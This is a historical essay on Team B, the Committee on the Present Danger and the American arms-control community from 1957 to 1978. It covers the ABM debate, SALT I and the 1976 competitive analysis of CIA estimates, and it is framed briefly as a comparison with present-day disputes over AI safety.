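# Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger: how rival experts challenged the arms-control community, and how far the AI safety debate resembles the case

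## Arms-control scientists and their first critics, 1957 to 1973

Team B was a panel of outside experts who in 1976 read secret American intelligence on the Soviet Union and reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had underrated Soviet nuclear aims. The Committee on the Present Danger (CPD) was a private group, formed the same year, that campaigned against the nuclear agreements Washington was negotiating with Moscow. Several people belonged to both, and some of them took office under President Ronald Reagan in 1981. Both groups were made up of counter-experts, people with recognised expertise who organise to challenge the experts a government already relies on. They opposed the arms-control community, meaning the scientists, strategists and officials who held that negotiated limits on nuclear weapons made both superpowers safer.

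AI policy in the 2020s has a similar dispute. The AI safety network consists of researchers, institutes, funders and officials who believe that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and needs special precautions. Its opponents are some national-security specialists and the accelerationists, who think faster AI development is beneficial and most safety regulation of it is harmful. How closely this resembles the arms-control dispute depends on what happened in that dispute, which began well before 1976, when long-range missiles arrived.

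### Missiles, retaliation and defence

By the 1960s each superpower could deliver nuclear weapons by bomber, land-based missile and submarine. Bombers took hours to arrive, while intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) took about half an hour. Most ICBMs stood in silos, underground concrete shafts that the other side could locate in satellite photographs. Submarine missiles were less accurate, but an enemy could not count on finding and destroying the submarines. The Soviet Union had shown in 1957 that it could build rockets of intercontinental range when it used one to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

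Nobody had a working defence against such missiles. This led to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. The term also refers to the doctrine that this condition is stabilising. If a country can still devastate its attacker after a surprise attack, the attacker gains nothing by going first. Neither side then has a reason to shoot early in a crisis, and neither needs more weapons than retaliation requires.

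Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, set a numerical threshold for this. In *Team B*, a retrospective on the panel he had led, the Harvard historian Richard Pipes (1986) gives the threshold as killing between a fifth and a third of the Soviet population and destroying half to three-quarters of Soviet industry. McNamara judged that 1,000 ICBMs, 41 submarines and 600 bombers would be enough to inflict that damage.

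On this reasoning, a country that defends its own cities can make war more likely. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one of them builds 200 interceptors. Against a full attack, the interceptors are close to useless. But if their owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the opponent's missiles, only 100 are left to fire back, and the interceptors might stop many of those. The opponent has to allow for this as soon as it sees the interceptors being built, so it builds more missiles or plans to fire sooner.

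Putting several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a separate target, was a cheap way to enlarge an attack. Engineers called these warheads MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles. They can overwhelm a defence, which is partly why both sides wanted them. They also weaken the logic of MAD. One missile with three warheads can threaten three silos, so the side that fires first may destroy more missiles than it uses.

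### An expert community and its channels

Political scientists later called the people who developed this theory and carried it into government an epistemic community. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of International Organization, defined the term as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy there. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is sound, and a common policy project. Governments turn to such networks when they cannot foresee the consequences of their choices. The experts interpret the problem, and if they win posts in ministries and international bodies, their view can become routine. Haas thought their influence was limited because the distribution of power still constrains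 what states will do.

In the same issue, Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) applied the idea to nuclear arms control. Leaders in most fields can learn from past failures, but there had been no war between nuclear powers to learn from. Leaders' expectations of one therefore rested on causal theories and abstract models, which an American community of scientists and strategists supplied. Adler described a kind of evolution in which experts generate ideas, politicians select some of them, and the chosen ideas persist and spread, at home and abroad, until rival governments share enough of an understanding to bargain. His account also reveals a weakness in the community's position, though this was not his main concern. No event could confirm the models, and a rival with equal command of the mathematics could offer others.

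Some readers of Adler's article would still like to repeat what the arms controllers achieved. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Adler's arms controllers to the effective altruism movement, from which part of the AI safety network grew. Its writer had already drawn on Adler for lessons about military AI.

These people shared the view that enemies could cooperate on weapons while remaining enemies. Smith and Hall (2002), in *Milestones in Strategic Arms Control, 1945–2000*, take their definition of arms control from a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who presented it as an enlargement of military strategy. Schelling and Halperin wrote that both sides wanted to avoid an unwanted war, to hold down the cost and risk of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war came. These aims differ from disarmament, since a country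 might serve them by keeping, or even improving, submarine missiles that could survive an attack.

Much of the thinking on arms control took place at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, and in seminars that Harvard and MIT faculty held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, around 1960. It reached the White House through the President's Science Advisory Committee, which President Dwight Eisenhower moved there under James Killian of MIT within weeks of Sputnik. Pipes dates civilian experts' involvement in making military strategy from this move. Scientists from both blocs also met privately at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 in the Nova Scotia village of that name. Adler would count such contacts as diffusion. Pipes thought they were a deception, in which Soviet delegates told credulous Americans that Moscow too wanted only parity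 and arms control.

In 1961 the community gained an office of its own, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). In *ACDA*, a short history, the veteran arms-control analyst Krepon places the agency's best years at the start, when its officials contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground and under water. President John Kennedy's advisers had designed the agency to look politically safe. Its first two directors, William Foster and Gerard Smith, were Republicans with long government service, and the banker and former defence secretary Robert Lovett joined its advisory committee to reassure sceptics. Eight years later Lovett lent his name to the community's first organised opponents.

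### The missile-defence fight of 1969

The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, traces the pressure for an American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to the late 1950s. The pressure grew in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union began to place interceptors around Moscow. In 1967, with hawks in Congress and the Joint Chiefs of Staff pushing for it, President Lyndon Johnson decided on a light system, Sentinel. McNamara, who did not want to speed up the arms race with Moscow, presented Sentinel to the public as a shield against China. Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, renamed the system Safeguard and asked for twelve sites. These were to stop a small or accidental attack and protect the silos of Minuteman, the main American ICBM. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the defence official Paul Nitze, Safeguard's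 primary purpose was to give American negotiators something to trade.

Safeguard's opponents in the Senate had the support of influential scientists, who, according to the National Security Archive's summary, doubted that anything so complex would work and feared that a large system would feed the arms race. *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a Federation of American Scientists newsletter on the scientists' side, gives a long list of objectors. It begins with four former presidential science advisers, including Killian, and goes on to the Nobel laureate Hans Bethe and the Pentagon's former research chief Herbert York. Both sides wanted a nuclear deterrent, but they disagreed over whether Safeguard served that aim. In *York Testifies on ABM*, York (1969) told a House subcommittee that he endorsed Nixon's aim of a credible deterrent, as had everyone who had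 so far testified to Congress on the subject.

Nitze thought it did. He had been deputy secretary of defence until January and had rejected MAD while serving under McNamara. He suspected that much of the opposition to Safeguard was really disgust with the war in Vietnam. He and Dean Acheson, President Harry Truman's Secretary of State, set up the Committee to Maintain a Prudent Defense Policy to lobby Congress. Acheson recruited Lovett and other senior figures from the Truman era and appealed to Democrats to remember their party's old foreign policy. Three graduate students, Peter Wilson, Paul Wolfowitz and Richard Perle, did the staff work. They came to the committee through Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago. According to the biography, all three were Wohlstetter's students, but according to the Powerbase wiki entry *Committee to Maintain a Prudent Defense Policy*,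 Perle came from Princeton. The three drafted material for Senator Henry Jackson of Washington, a Democrat who was liberal on domestic policy and firmly supported defence spending.

Safeguard survived in the Senate by one vote in August 1969. Powerbase's *Political Warfare Timeline 1969* gives the count as 51 to 50, which must include the vice-president's vote. Almost any contribution could have been decisive with so thin a margin, so we cannot judge from the result how much the committee mattered. Its longer-term effect came through its staff's later work. Wilson joined RAND, Wolfowitz went to ACDA, and Perle went to work for Jackson.

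Wohlstetter and George Rathjens, an MIT professor who opposed Safeguard, continued to argue after the vote about what share of Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack in the mid-1970s. Rathjens estimated about a quarter, and Wohlstetter about 5 per cent. They made different assumptions about matters such as how much blast a silo could withstand and whether Soviet commanders could send replacements for missiles that failed. Davis and Schilling (1973), who examined such calculations in detail, trace the dispute from hearings of the Senate Armed Services Committee to the letters page of the New York Times. It then reached the Operations Research Society of America, the professional body for people who apply mathematics to practical decisions.

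Wohlstetter had asked the society to investigate, and its committee sided with him on most points, finding serious errors in the analysis that Safeguard's opponents had offered. *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research*, a later set of letters in the society's journal, says the report filled the whole September 1971 issue and combined new professional guidelines with the conflicting testimony of 1969. Five of the society's twelve council members objected in a minority statement, and the Federation of American Scientists also complained in a headline.

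Both reactions have some merit. Experts who testify with numbers should expect other people to check them, and Wohlstetter's arithmetic was the more careful. But he won only a narrow point. Even if only one silo in twenty survived, the submarines would still be at sea, and his calculation had no bearing on whether Safeguard's radars and interceptors would work. A finding about one input to the argument was easy to mistake for a finding about the policy. *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, a friendly newspaper column, used it to urge readers to re-examine the whole affair.

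### SALT I, Senator Jackson and the removals

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Gerard Smith, who now ran ACDA, led the American delegation, and Nitze represented the Pentagon on it. While preparing for the talks, Nitze had come across an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would stop building up its forces once it matched the United States. He telephoned Daniel Graham of the Defense Intelligence Agency to ask for the evidence. By Nitze's account there was none, only a consensus "based on guesswork and hope". He saw this as mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent reasons the way you would. Mirror-imaging became the critics' regular complaint about American intelligence.

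Nitze then persuaded a Pentagon office to set up a "Red Team" that would consider the talks from the Soviet delegation's point of view, and he arranged for a friend, Charles Burton Marshall, to lead it. The team predicted that Moscow would treat the talks as another front in the Cold War, as Nitze already expected. According to his biographer, Nitze did not consider whether Washington was doing the same. A team is a weak test of its sponsor's view if the sponsor picks a like-minded chairman, however good its members are.

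Nitze worried most about throw-weight, the payload a missile can lift. The Soviet SS-9 weighed about 180 tons at launch, compared with about 35 for the newest Minuteman. Once Soviet engineers mastered MIRVs, they could load far more warheads on each missile, and Nitze told Nixon that the United States might face a three-to-one disadvantage in payload if it had no MIRVs of its own. He proposed allowing each side up to 500 ICBM launchers of limited volume and 1,300 other delivery systems. He also wanted to settle limits and reductions together, because he doubted that Congress would keep paying for bargaining chips after a first, partial deal. At the same meeting, he said that McNamara's planners had already intended to put multiple warheads on American missiles when they discussed freezing the number of missiles. Pipes later described that freeze as unilateral restraint, which is hard to reconcile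 with what Nitze told the President.

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted an agreement before the 1972 election, and Kissinger settled the critical terms himself, largely bypassing Smith, Nitze and ACDA's specialists. The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors at each, far too few to protect a country. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

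The treaty was the arms-control community's greatest success, and the Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. It legally committed the superpowers to stay vulnerable to each other, as the theory recommended. Politicians selected the idea because it served them, which fits Adler's scheme better than the picture of scientists dictating policy. The biography cites the historian John Maurer, who found that Nixon and Kissinger privately thought their kind of arms control would favour the United States in the competition.

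The Interim Agreement gave the critics an opportunity. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 ICBM launchers against 1,054 American ones, and up to 950 submarine missile tubes against 710. The count left out bombers and multiple warheads, where the United States led, but the numbers looked like a concession. Jackson, with Perle on his staff, won an amendment to the resolution of approval, in which Congress asked that any future treaty not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Nixon also let Jackson choose Lieutenant General Edward Rowny as the Joint Chiefs' new representative at SALT, which a U.S. Department of Defense history calls an unusual privilege.

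Rowny replaced Royal Allison at about the time Smith left both of his posts, early in 1973. Smith's deputy at ACDA, Philip Farley, left that year too, and Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in the same period. A newspaper columnist, in a piece reprinted in the Congressional Record, lamented "the dismantling of the disarmament and arms control apparatus" and found it mysterious so soon after the Moscow agreements. In April the President sent Congress ACDA's report for 1972 and called that year the most rewarding in the agency's history, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

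Fred Iklé, a strategist who had worked at RAND, succeeded Smith at ACDA. Carter (1973), in *Arms Control Agency: New Captain of a Disabled Ship*, a report in the journal Science, compared him with his predecessors. Foster had been deputy secretary of defence and Smith an assistant secretary of state, while Iklé was an academic with no diplomatic or high-level government experience. Carter took the choice as a sign that ACDA was to become a sort of think tank, without the leading role in negotiations.

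These changes removed the agency's most experienced advocates within a year of its greatest success. Writers on the period often call the changes a purge and attribute it to Jackson, and Rowny's appointment is the clearest evidence of his influence. Some of the other departures may have been ordinary second-term turnover, and the White House, which had run SALT through Kissinger, had its own reasons to want a weaker ACDA.

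### Whether the scientists shut out dissent

In 1986, Pipes offered a different history of these years. He wrote that once scientists had political influence, they tolerated no opposition to their shared opinion and ostracised those who disagreed. His main example was Edward Teller, the physicist who did much to create the hydrogen bomb. By his account, the scientists kept Teller and everyone who thought like him off the President's advisory committee in 1957, and the resulting consensus let them advise presidents "with singular authority". Pipes held that they kept this dominance until Reagan took office.

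The charge has some support. Teller did not sit on the committee, and in 1969 four former presidential science advisers publicly opposed Safeguard. Such agreement among senior advisers is striking, but it does not show how they came to agree. People who have studied the same classified programmes may reach the same view without driving anyone out.

The charge is a poor description of scientific advice in general. Teller became director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1958 and testified before the Senate against the 1963 test ban. John Foster, a later director of the same laboratory, ran the Pentagon's research from 1965 and defended Safeguard with his own calculations in 1969. A missile-defence task force of the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's panel of outside scientific advisers, set out to consider only technical matters but concluded that there appeared to be a need for deployment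 (Defense Science Board 1966). The arms-control scientists also lost on Sentinel in 1967 and on Safeguard in 1969, and Nixon abolished their committee in 1973, all of which would be surprising if they had the dominant voice.

Pipes conceded that the scientists were divided on certain issues. He described one group around Bethe that wanted deterrence through agreements and another around Teller that wanted it through strength. Both groups, he said, believed that nuclear weapons had no rational use except to deter. His complaint about Teller's exclusion is therefore narrower than it first appears, because the exclusion kept one school of deterrence off one committee. Pipes thought American experts had wrongly ignored the view that a nuclear war could be fought and won, but by his own account Teller did not hold that view either.

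Adler's reading fits the record better. He described the arms-control community as several factions that found common ground against various intellectual and policy rivals. Wohlstetter's case shows how blurred the community's boundary was. At RAND in the 1950s he had made his name by arguing that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on their bases, and that deterrence therefore depended on forces able to survive a first strike. The arms controllers built on that premise. By Haas's criteria, he and Rathjens shared the goal of preventing nuclear war, the belief that vulnerable forces invite attack, and the expectation that calculation would settle the matter. They disagreed about policy and about how much to trust the Soviet Union to see things the same way.

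By the end of 1973 several of the critics worked in government. Iklé, who had attacked reliance on MAD in Foreign Affairs that January, ran ACDA with Wolfowitz on his staff, and he stayed until January 1977. Perle worked in Jackson's office. Rowny was on the SALT delegation, as was Nitze, who remained until 1974, two years before he helped to found the CPD. In articles published in 1974, Wohlstetter turned his criticism to the intelligence agencies, accusing them of underestimating Soviet missile deployments year after year.

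## How the Team B exercise was set up and run, 1974 to 1978

The charge that American intelligence underrated the Soviet Union rested on a count by Wohlstetter (1974). In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, he collected the long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that defence secretaries had included in their posture statements, the yearly reports in which they justified their budgets to Congress. He found 51 forecasts, made from 1962 onwards, that he could check by the middle of 1972. Each gave a low and a high figure. In February 1962, for example, the Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to have between 350 and 650 ICBM launchers by mid-1967. The actual number was about 570, within the range but above its midpoint of 500.

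Most of the forecasts did worse. The low figure never exceeded the number the Soviet Union later deployed. The midpoint exceeded it twice, and even the high figure exceeded it only nine times.

| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint too high | High figure too high | Average midpoint as a share of the real number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
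| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |

These averages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because the missile totals included launchers that American intelligence had already seen finished or under construction. So Wohlstetter also compared the predicted and actual increases. The ICBM force grew by about three times the midpoint of the predicted increases, and the submarine missile force by about twice the midpoint.

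Wohlstetter was arguing against a common explanation of the arms race, in which the Pentagon assumes the worst about Soviet plans and builds too much, which provokes Moscow into building more. The usual example was the missile gap, a Soviet lead in ICBMs that Washington expected after Sputnik but that never appeared. Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over this mistake had led officials to underestimate Soviet forces instead. They also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities, so each time the force grew, they expected it to stop growing. In a sequel, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), he added that a high forecast need not lead to a large response. McNamara, for example, had decided against a heavy missile defence because he expected Soviet forces to grow large enough to defeat it.

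The count is sound within its limits, but the 51 forecasts are not independent tests. Successive secretaries were predicting the same Soviet building programme, often for several years at once, so one misjudgement could spoil many forecasts. The series also starts just after the missile gap, when forecasts had been too high rather than too low. And it covers only numbers, so it doesn't measure how well analysts understood why Moscow wanted the missiles.

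The figures came from the secretaries' statements, not from the CIA. Paul S. Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, describes them as data from intelligence reports, but Wohlstetter explained that he had deliberately used the statements because they were more precise and bore directly on weapons programmes. He still had some reason to apply the result to the intelligence agencies, because the Secretary of Defense had assured Congress that the top of his range was higher than the highest figure in the intelligence estimates.

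Paul C. Warnke, a former defence official and the younger Warnke's grandfather, replied to Wohlstetter in 1975 without disputing the count or rebutting the charge of underestimation. He thought a lead in numbers was of no use to either country, and he proposed that Washington suspend many of its new programmes and see whether Moscow would do the same.

In the same period, according to Pipes, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8 per cent of national product to 11–13 per cent. The higher estimate did not by itself mean more weapons. If a tank costs twice as much to make as analysts had believed, estimated spending on tanks doubles while the number of tanks stays the same. But the revision showed that the agency had been badly wrong about a basic quantity, and people who already distrusted its judgment of Soviet aims took notice.

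### An old quarrel over the estimates

The dispute was over the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Soviet strategic forces, issued yearly as NIE 11-3/8. An NIE is the intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a question. Giordana Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* shows that officials had been fighting over these estimates since the mid-1960s. The small Office of National Estimates drafted them, pressing the agencies to agree on a text and putting any remaining dissent in footnotes.

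The idea of bringing in outsiders also predated Team B. In 1966 Henry Owen, who ran the State Department's planning staff, suggested that a group of inside and outside experts reconsider Soviet intentions before the government decided on missile defence. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff dismissed this as "another Gaither panel", referring to a 1957 committee that had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear forces.

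Presidents and their appointees also put pressure on the estimators. Pipes remembered the pressure as favouring détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow. He wrote that in 1969 and 1970 the Nixon White House told analysts to assess Soviet hardware and not Soviet purposes, which let comfortable assumptions go unexamined. But in the clearest case Pulcini documents, the pressure was to support a more alarming view of Soviet weapons. In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who needed a strong argument for Safeguard, told Congress that the big SS-9 missile carried MIRVs or soon would. The Office of National Estimates would not confirm this. Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, let the office's finding stand but had his analysts add compromise wording, and several agencies recorded dissents in the footnotes.

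In 1971 Nixon ordered a review from James Schlesinger, a budget official, who recommended more competition in interpreting evidence. Two years later William Colby, the new Director of Central Intelligence, abolished the Office of National Estimates and divided its work among individual National Intelligence Officers who reported to him. He hoped this would allow more dissent and bring the estimates closer to what policymakers wanted. Abolishing the office did little to quiet the critics, though it had been the body that resisted them.

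### From PFIAB's letter to three panels

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) now led the criticism. Its part-time members were executives, retired officers and public figures who reviewed the agencies' work for the President, and they included the weapons scientists Edward Teller and John Foster. Pipes readily conceded that the board leaned towards sceptics of arms control. In April 1974, before Wohlstetter's articles appeared, the board had warned that Soviet leaders saw themselves as close to overall superiority. Daniel Graham, who became director of the Defense Intelligence Agency that year, cited Wohlstetter when he pressed for action on the estimates.

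In August 1975 PFIAB's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, wrote to President Gerald Ford proposing a "competitive analysis" under the National Security Council. Outsiders would read the same secret material as the government's analysts, to see whether it could support a different conclusion. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on its inquiry into the affair, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), Colby suggested that PFIAB first examine the estimate then in preparation and decide afterwards what it wanted. The agencies' chiefs unanimously supported him, and Ford accepted the delay.

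Colby made two further concessions. The 1975 estimate included more on Soviet intentions and more space for dissenting agencies, according to Pulcini, but PFIAB still found its methods inadequate. Colby also had serving and recently retired CIA staff review the agency's record on three questions: Soviet air defence, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Lionel Olmer, PFIAB's executive secretary, recalled that the review ran to about 75 pages and was so damning that Colby's successor had no choice but to accept the experiment. Olmer worked for the board that wanted the experiment, so his account should be treated with some caution. The review's three questions became the subjects of the three outside panels.

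The successor was George H. W. Bush, the future president. PFIAB renewed its proposal in April 1976, now suggesting that the Director of Central Intelligence run the exercise himself. Bush agreed, and by June he and Leo Cherne, the board's new chairman, had settled the rules. Hard-liners in the Republican Party were challenging Ford's candidacy that spring, and Pulcini concludes that this pressure led him to give in to PFIAB.

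Three groups of outsiders would work from the same raw intelligence as the CIA's own drafters. One would study missile accuracy, another defence against low-flying aircraft, and the third Soviet strategic objectives. They had until November, so that the drafters could revise the estimate before it was due in December. The drafters, led by the National Intelligence Officer Howard Stoertz, became known as Team A, although they had begun the scheduled estimate before anyone recruited the outsiders. The estimate covered much more than the three disputed questions. The Defense Department had more people on Team A than the CIA or the State Department did. The name "Team B" has come to mean the panel on objectives.

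### Choosing Team B

Accounts differ on who picked the outsiders. Pulcini writes that Bush asked PFIAB to appoint them. Pipes insisted that the CIA did the recruiting. According to the Senate committee, the CIA made the arrangements and PFIAB's members took an active part in the selection. In Pipes's account, the most detailed for Team B, the CIA approached two other people to lead the panel before him. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger would not release one of them from government service, and the other declined. Bush then chose Pipes on his staff's recommendation.

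Pipes was a historian of Russia with little experience of weapons. His criticism of détente had drawn Senator Jackson's attention. He had also directed studies of Soviet foreign policy for a research institute in Washington. He worried that he lacked the technical knowledge for the job, but Richard Foster, who ran the institute, persuaded him that analysts had looked at missiles for too long without considering the people who controlled them.

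John Paisley, a retired CIA official who acted as the agency's liaison, gave him a list of candidates. Pipes took only two names from it, the Air Force generals John Vogt and Jasper Welch. He proposed nine more people and the CIA accepted seven. Three of them were Nitze, Wolfowitz and Graham, who had just retired from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The others were:

- William Van Cleave, a professor who had served on the SALT I delegation
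- Seymour Weiss, a diplomat who had run the State Department's politico-military bureau
- Foy Kohler, a former ambassador to Moscow
- Thomas Wolfe, a RAND specialist in Soviet military doctrine

Pipes passed over most of the CIA's list because he thought Soviet leaders did not separate military aims from political ones, and he wanted people who could judge both. That is a fair reason to look beyond weapons engineers, but it does not explain why the panel had no prominent defender of the view it was examining, that Moscow accepted deterrence. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (CIA, 1977), a draft review by the intelligence community's staff, gives a simpler explanation. The organisers chose the members "by design" from critics who already thought Soviet goals more threatening than the government believed, hoping they would build a well-documented case.

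### At work, August to October 1976

Team B first met on 18 August 1976, according to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Pipes remembered the date as 25 August, which is the date of the second meeting in the minutes. The participants agreed at the first meeting to produce a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. The staff ordered the library of documents they were to work from after the meeting.

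This fits poorly with Pipes's later claim that the team formed its view only after studying the evidence. Several members already knew earlier estimates from their government jobs, though, and they could doubt the CIA's assumptions without having reached a conclusion about Soviet aims. Pipes had asked CIA officials whether they wanted judges or advocates, and they told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the estimate. But the team decided on advocacy before it had read the material that would show whether it disagreed.

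Team B's members did argue with one another. On 8 September Graham said that the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and that deterrence was a side benefit. Vogt answered that Soviet leaders would rather avoid war, and wanted strategic forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use its own to defend its allies. Welch warned his colleagues that they too might fall into mirror-imaging. Pipes recalled that the final part of the report caused so much trouble that the team considered separate majority and minority statements. All sides in these disputes assumed that Soviet leaders meant to gain from their weapons, and differed over how.

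Team B and the CIA clashed over what Team B was supposed to do. The Senate committee later complained that the team spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although PFIAB and Bush had agreed that it would offer alternatives to parts of the current one. While the team was working, the CIA asked it to avoid "recriminations". Pipes refused because he thought an alternative estimate would be wasted if the agency went back to its old methods the next year.

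The minutes partly support him. Pipes told the first meeting that PFIAB had set no fixed mandate, and that this was perhaps just as well. In September he put his plan to Robert Galvin, the PFIAB member responsible for the exercise. Galvin approved recommendations on how to improve the estimates and even let the team consider domestic political pressure on the drafters. If Team B went beyond what Bush had agreed to, one of the exercise's sponsors had approved it.

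The team was less separate from PFIAB than Pipes later suggested. He told the Senate that he had not met any of the board's members before he joined the team and that he had spoken to Galvin only once. But the schedule of 18 August included sending the draft to Wohlstetter, Teller and Foster for possible comment, though they may never have seen it. Teller and Foster belonged to the board that would hear the results, and they and Galvin had been the members of the committee that criticized the 1975 estimate.

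### The technical panels

The three groups compared notes on 9 September. According to the minutes, Roland Herbst reported for the panel on missile accuracy. His group thought the newest Soviet missiles, the SS-16 to SS-19, were designed to be highly accurate, and it thought the estimate underrated Soviet guidance instruments. But he also said that nobody could work out a missile's accuracy from its design, and that there was no information on the quality of the guidance systems in the SS-18 and SS-19. American experience with Minuteman had shown that a guidance system could turn out better or worse than its makers expected.

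Charles Lerch and Jim Drake spoke about air defence. Drake thought Soviet defences could probably cut the bombers getting through to 10 or 15 per cent of the original force, and Lerch expected both the old B-52 and the planned B-1 to have great difficulty. They also raised points against their own assessments. Drake said Soviet forces practised low-altitude defence less than he would have expected, although Lerch replied that the number of exercises was rising. American intelligence had found only a few of the relevant defence posts, and cruise missiles would be an effective answer if the United States built them. Both men said they had more data than they had time to evaluate.

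The technical panels also thought the estimates too relaxed, but the Senate committee found their sessions with the government's analysts the most rewarding part of the exercise, with give and take on both sides and a clearly constructive result. The technical nature of their questions helps explain this. Two engineers who disagree about a guidance system can at least agree on what evidence would settle the matter, and each can shift position a little without giving up a view of the world. Team B, by contrast, was asking what Soviet leaders wanted. The committee credited it with some useful technical criticism, but found little give and take on the broader issues.

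### The November meeting, the December briefings and the leaks

Team A and Team B exchanged drafts at the end of October and met at Langley on 5 November to criticise each other's work before a crowded room. Stoertz sat at the back and let his junior staff begin. According to Pipes, a member of Team B asked the agency's opening speaker a question he could not answer, and he sat with his mouth open until Stoertz stepped in.

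Pipes enjoyed this story, but the Senate committee confirmed its main point. It criticised the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" opponents. Some of the analysts had only recently left graduate school, and they faced generals, professors and former senior officials, so the afternoon's debate tested poise and rank at least as much as understanding of Soviet strategy.

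Stoertz and Pipes presented their findings to PFIAB on 2 December. Pipes listened "with mounting disbelief" as Team A presented an estimate that he thought now agreed with Team B on every essential point. The CIA had refused to declassify Team B's report, and that same day some of the team's members discussed how to reach more readers. Pipes said he would ask PFIAB to release the report as widely as possible, and he suggested publishing articles that avoided secret information. Wolfowitz feared that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit the team. On 21 December all the panels gave summaries to a large intelligence audience at Langley, and Bush signed the revised estimate.

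William Beecher of the Boston Globe had already described Team B's work and named some of its members on 20 October, while the panel was still drafting its report. On 17 December he quoted sources who called the report a devastating indictment of the CIA's estimators. Other newspapers paid little attention until 26 December, when David Binder reported on the front page of the New York Times that a new CIA estimate found the Soviet Union seeking superiority in arms.

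The Senate committee could not establish who had leaked. The articles helped Team B's cause, and its members had wanted publicity, but that does not show that any of them was Beecher's source. The Times article had sources outside Team B as well. Pipes gave Binder, his former student at Harvard, a short interview at an airport after Binder said he had already talked to Bush and to Richard Lehman, a senior CIA official. Lehman confirmed this and encouraged Pipes to talk too.

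The publicity came between Jimmy Carter's election and his inauguration. Carter had promised to pursue a SALT II treaty and to cut $5 billion from the defence budget, so many journalists and legislators saw the exercise as an attempt to constrain him. Kissinger, who was leaving office in January, called it an effort to sabotage SALT II. Pipes argued convincingly that the exercise could not have been aimed at Carter, because PFIAB had proposed it in 1975 and Bush had approved it by June 1976, months before anyone knew that Carter would win. His argument does not cover the leaks, which might have been aimed at Carter.

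### How far the estimate changed

Pipes maintained that the CIA gave way. The draft he saw in October differed little from earlier estimates, and the version he heard on 2 December matched his own team's position. He suspected Bush had ordered the revision after the 5 November meeting, but admitted he did not know.

Replying to Pipes in 1986, Stoertz disputed his account. He said the estimates had been growing more pessimistic for several years, mainly because the Soviet Union kept building at the same pace after the 1972 agreements. He said his drafters adjusted the 1976 text to meet valid points from all three panels but did not adopt the panels' views, some of which he thought extreme. The Senate committee likewise rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". The 1977 CIA review of estimates since 1960 found that the appraisal of the threat had changed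 slowly, and attributed the change to constant reassessment of the evidence.

Stoertz and Pipes each had a stake in the dispute, Stoertz in his work and Pipes in his influence, so a more useful witness is Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, a Republican who supported Team B. In 1978 he complained that the 1976 estimate mentioned that Soviet planners thought about winning wars but still measured both sides' forces by the standards of MAD. Team B's main argument, which Wallop shared, was that those standards made no sense when applied to Soviet forces. If the estimate still used them, Team A had not accepted Team B's position on every essential point. The wording about Soviet aims probably did become darker between October and December, partly because of Team B, but the drafters kept their own framework. In answer to Stoertz, Pipes said that a comparison of the October draft with the final text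 would prove him right once the government released them.

### The Senate committee divides

The Senate committee published its findings in February 1978. According to Pipes, a first draft had accused Team B of conspiring with PFIAB and leaking to the press. He blamed its main author, Harold Ford, who had recently retired from the CIA and later returned to it. After Graham heard about the draft, he, Pipes and Nitze got permission to read it and sent in rebuttals. The committee rechecked the record and accepted some of their comments.

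The version that came out of that process is more measured. The committee thought outside review of the estimates was legitimate and should continue. It agreed with some of Team B's criticisms and found that the official estimate treated Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful. But it concluded that the panel on objectives represented only one segment of opinion, and that the panel's composition had predetermined the result. The committee wanted future panels to be broadly representative and their sponsors to supervise them more closely. It did not try to judge whose view of the Soviet Union was correct.

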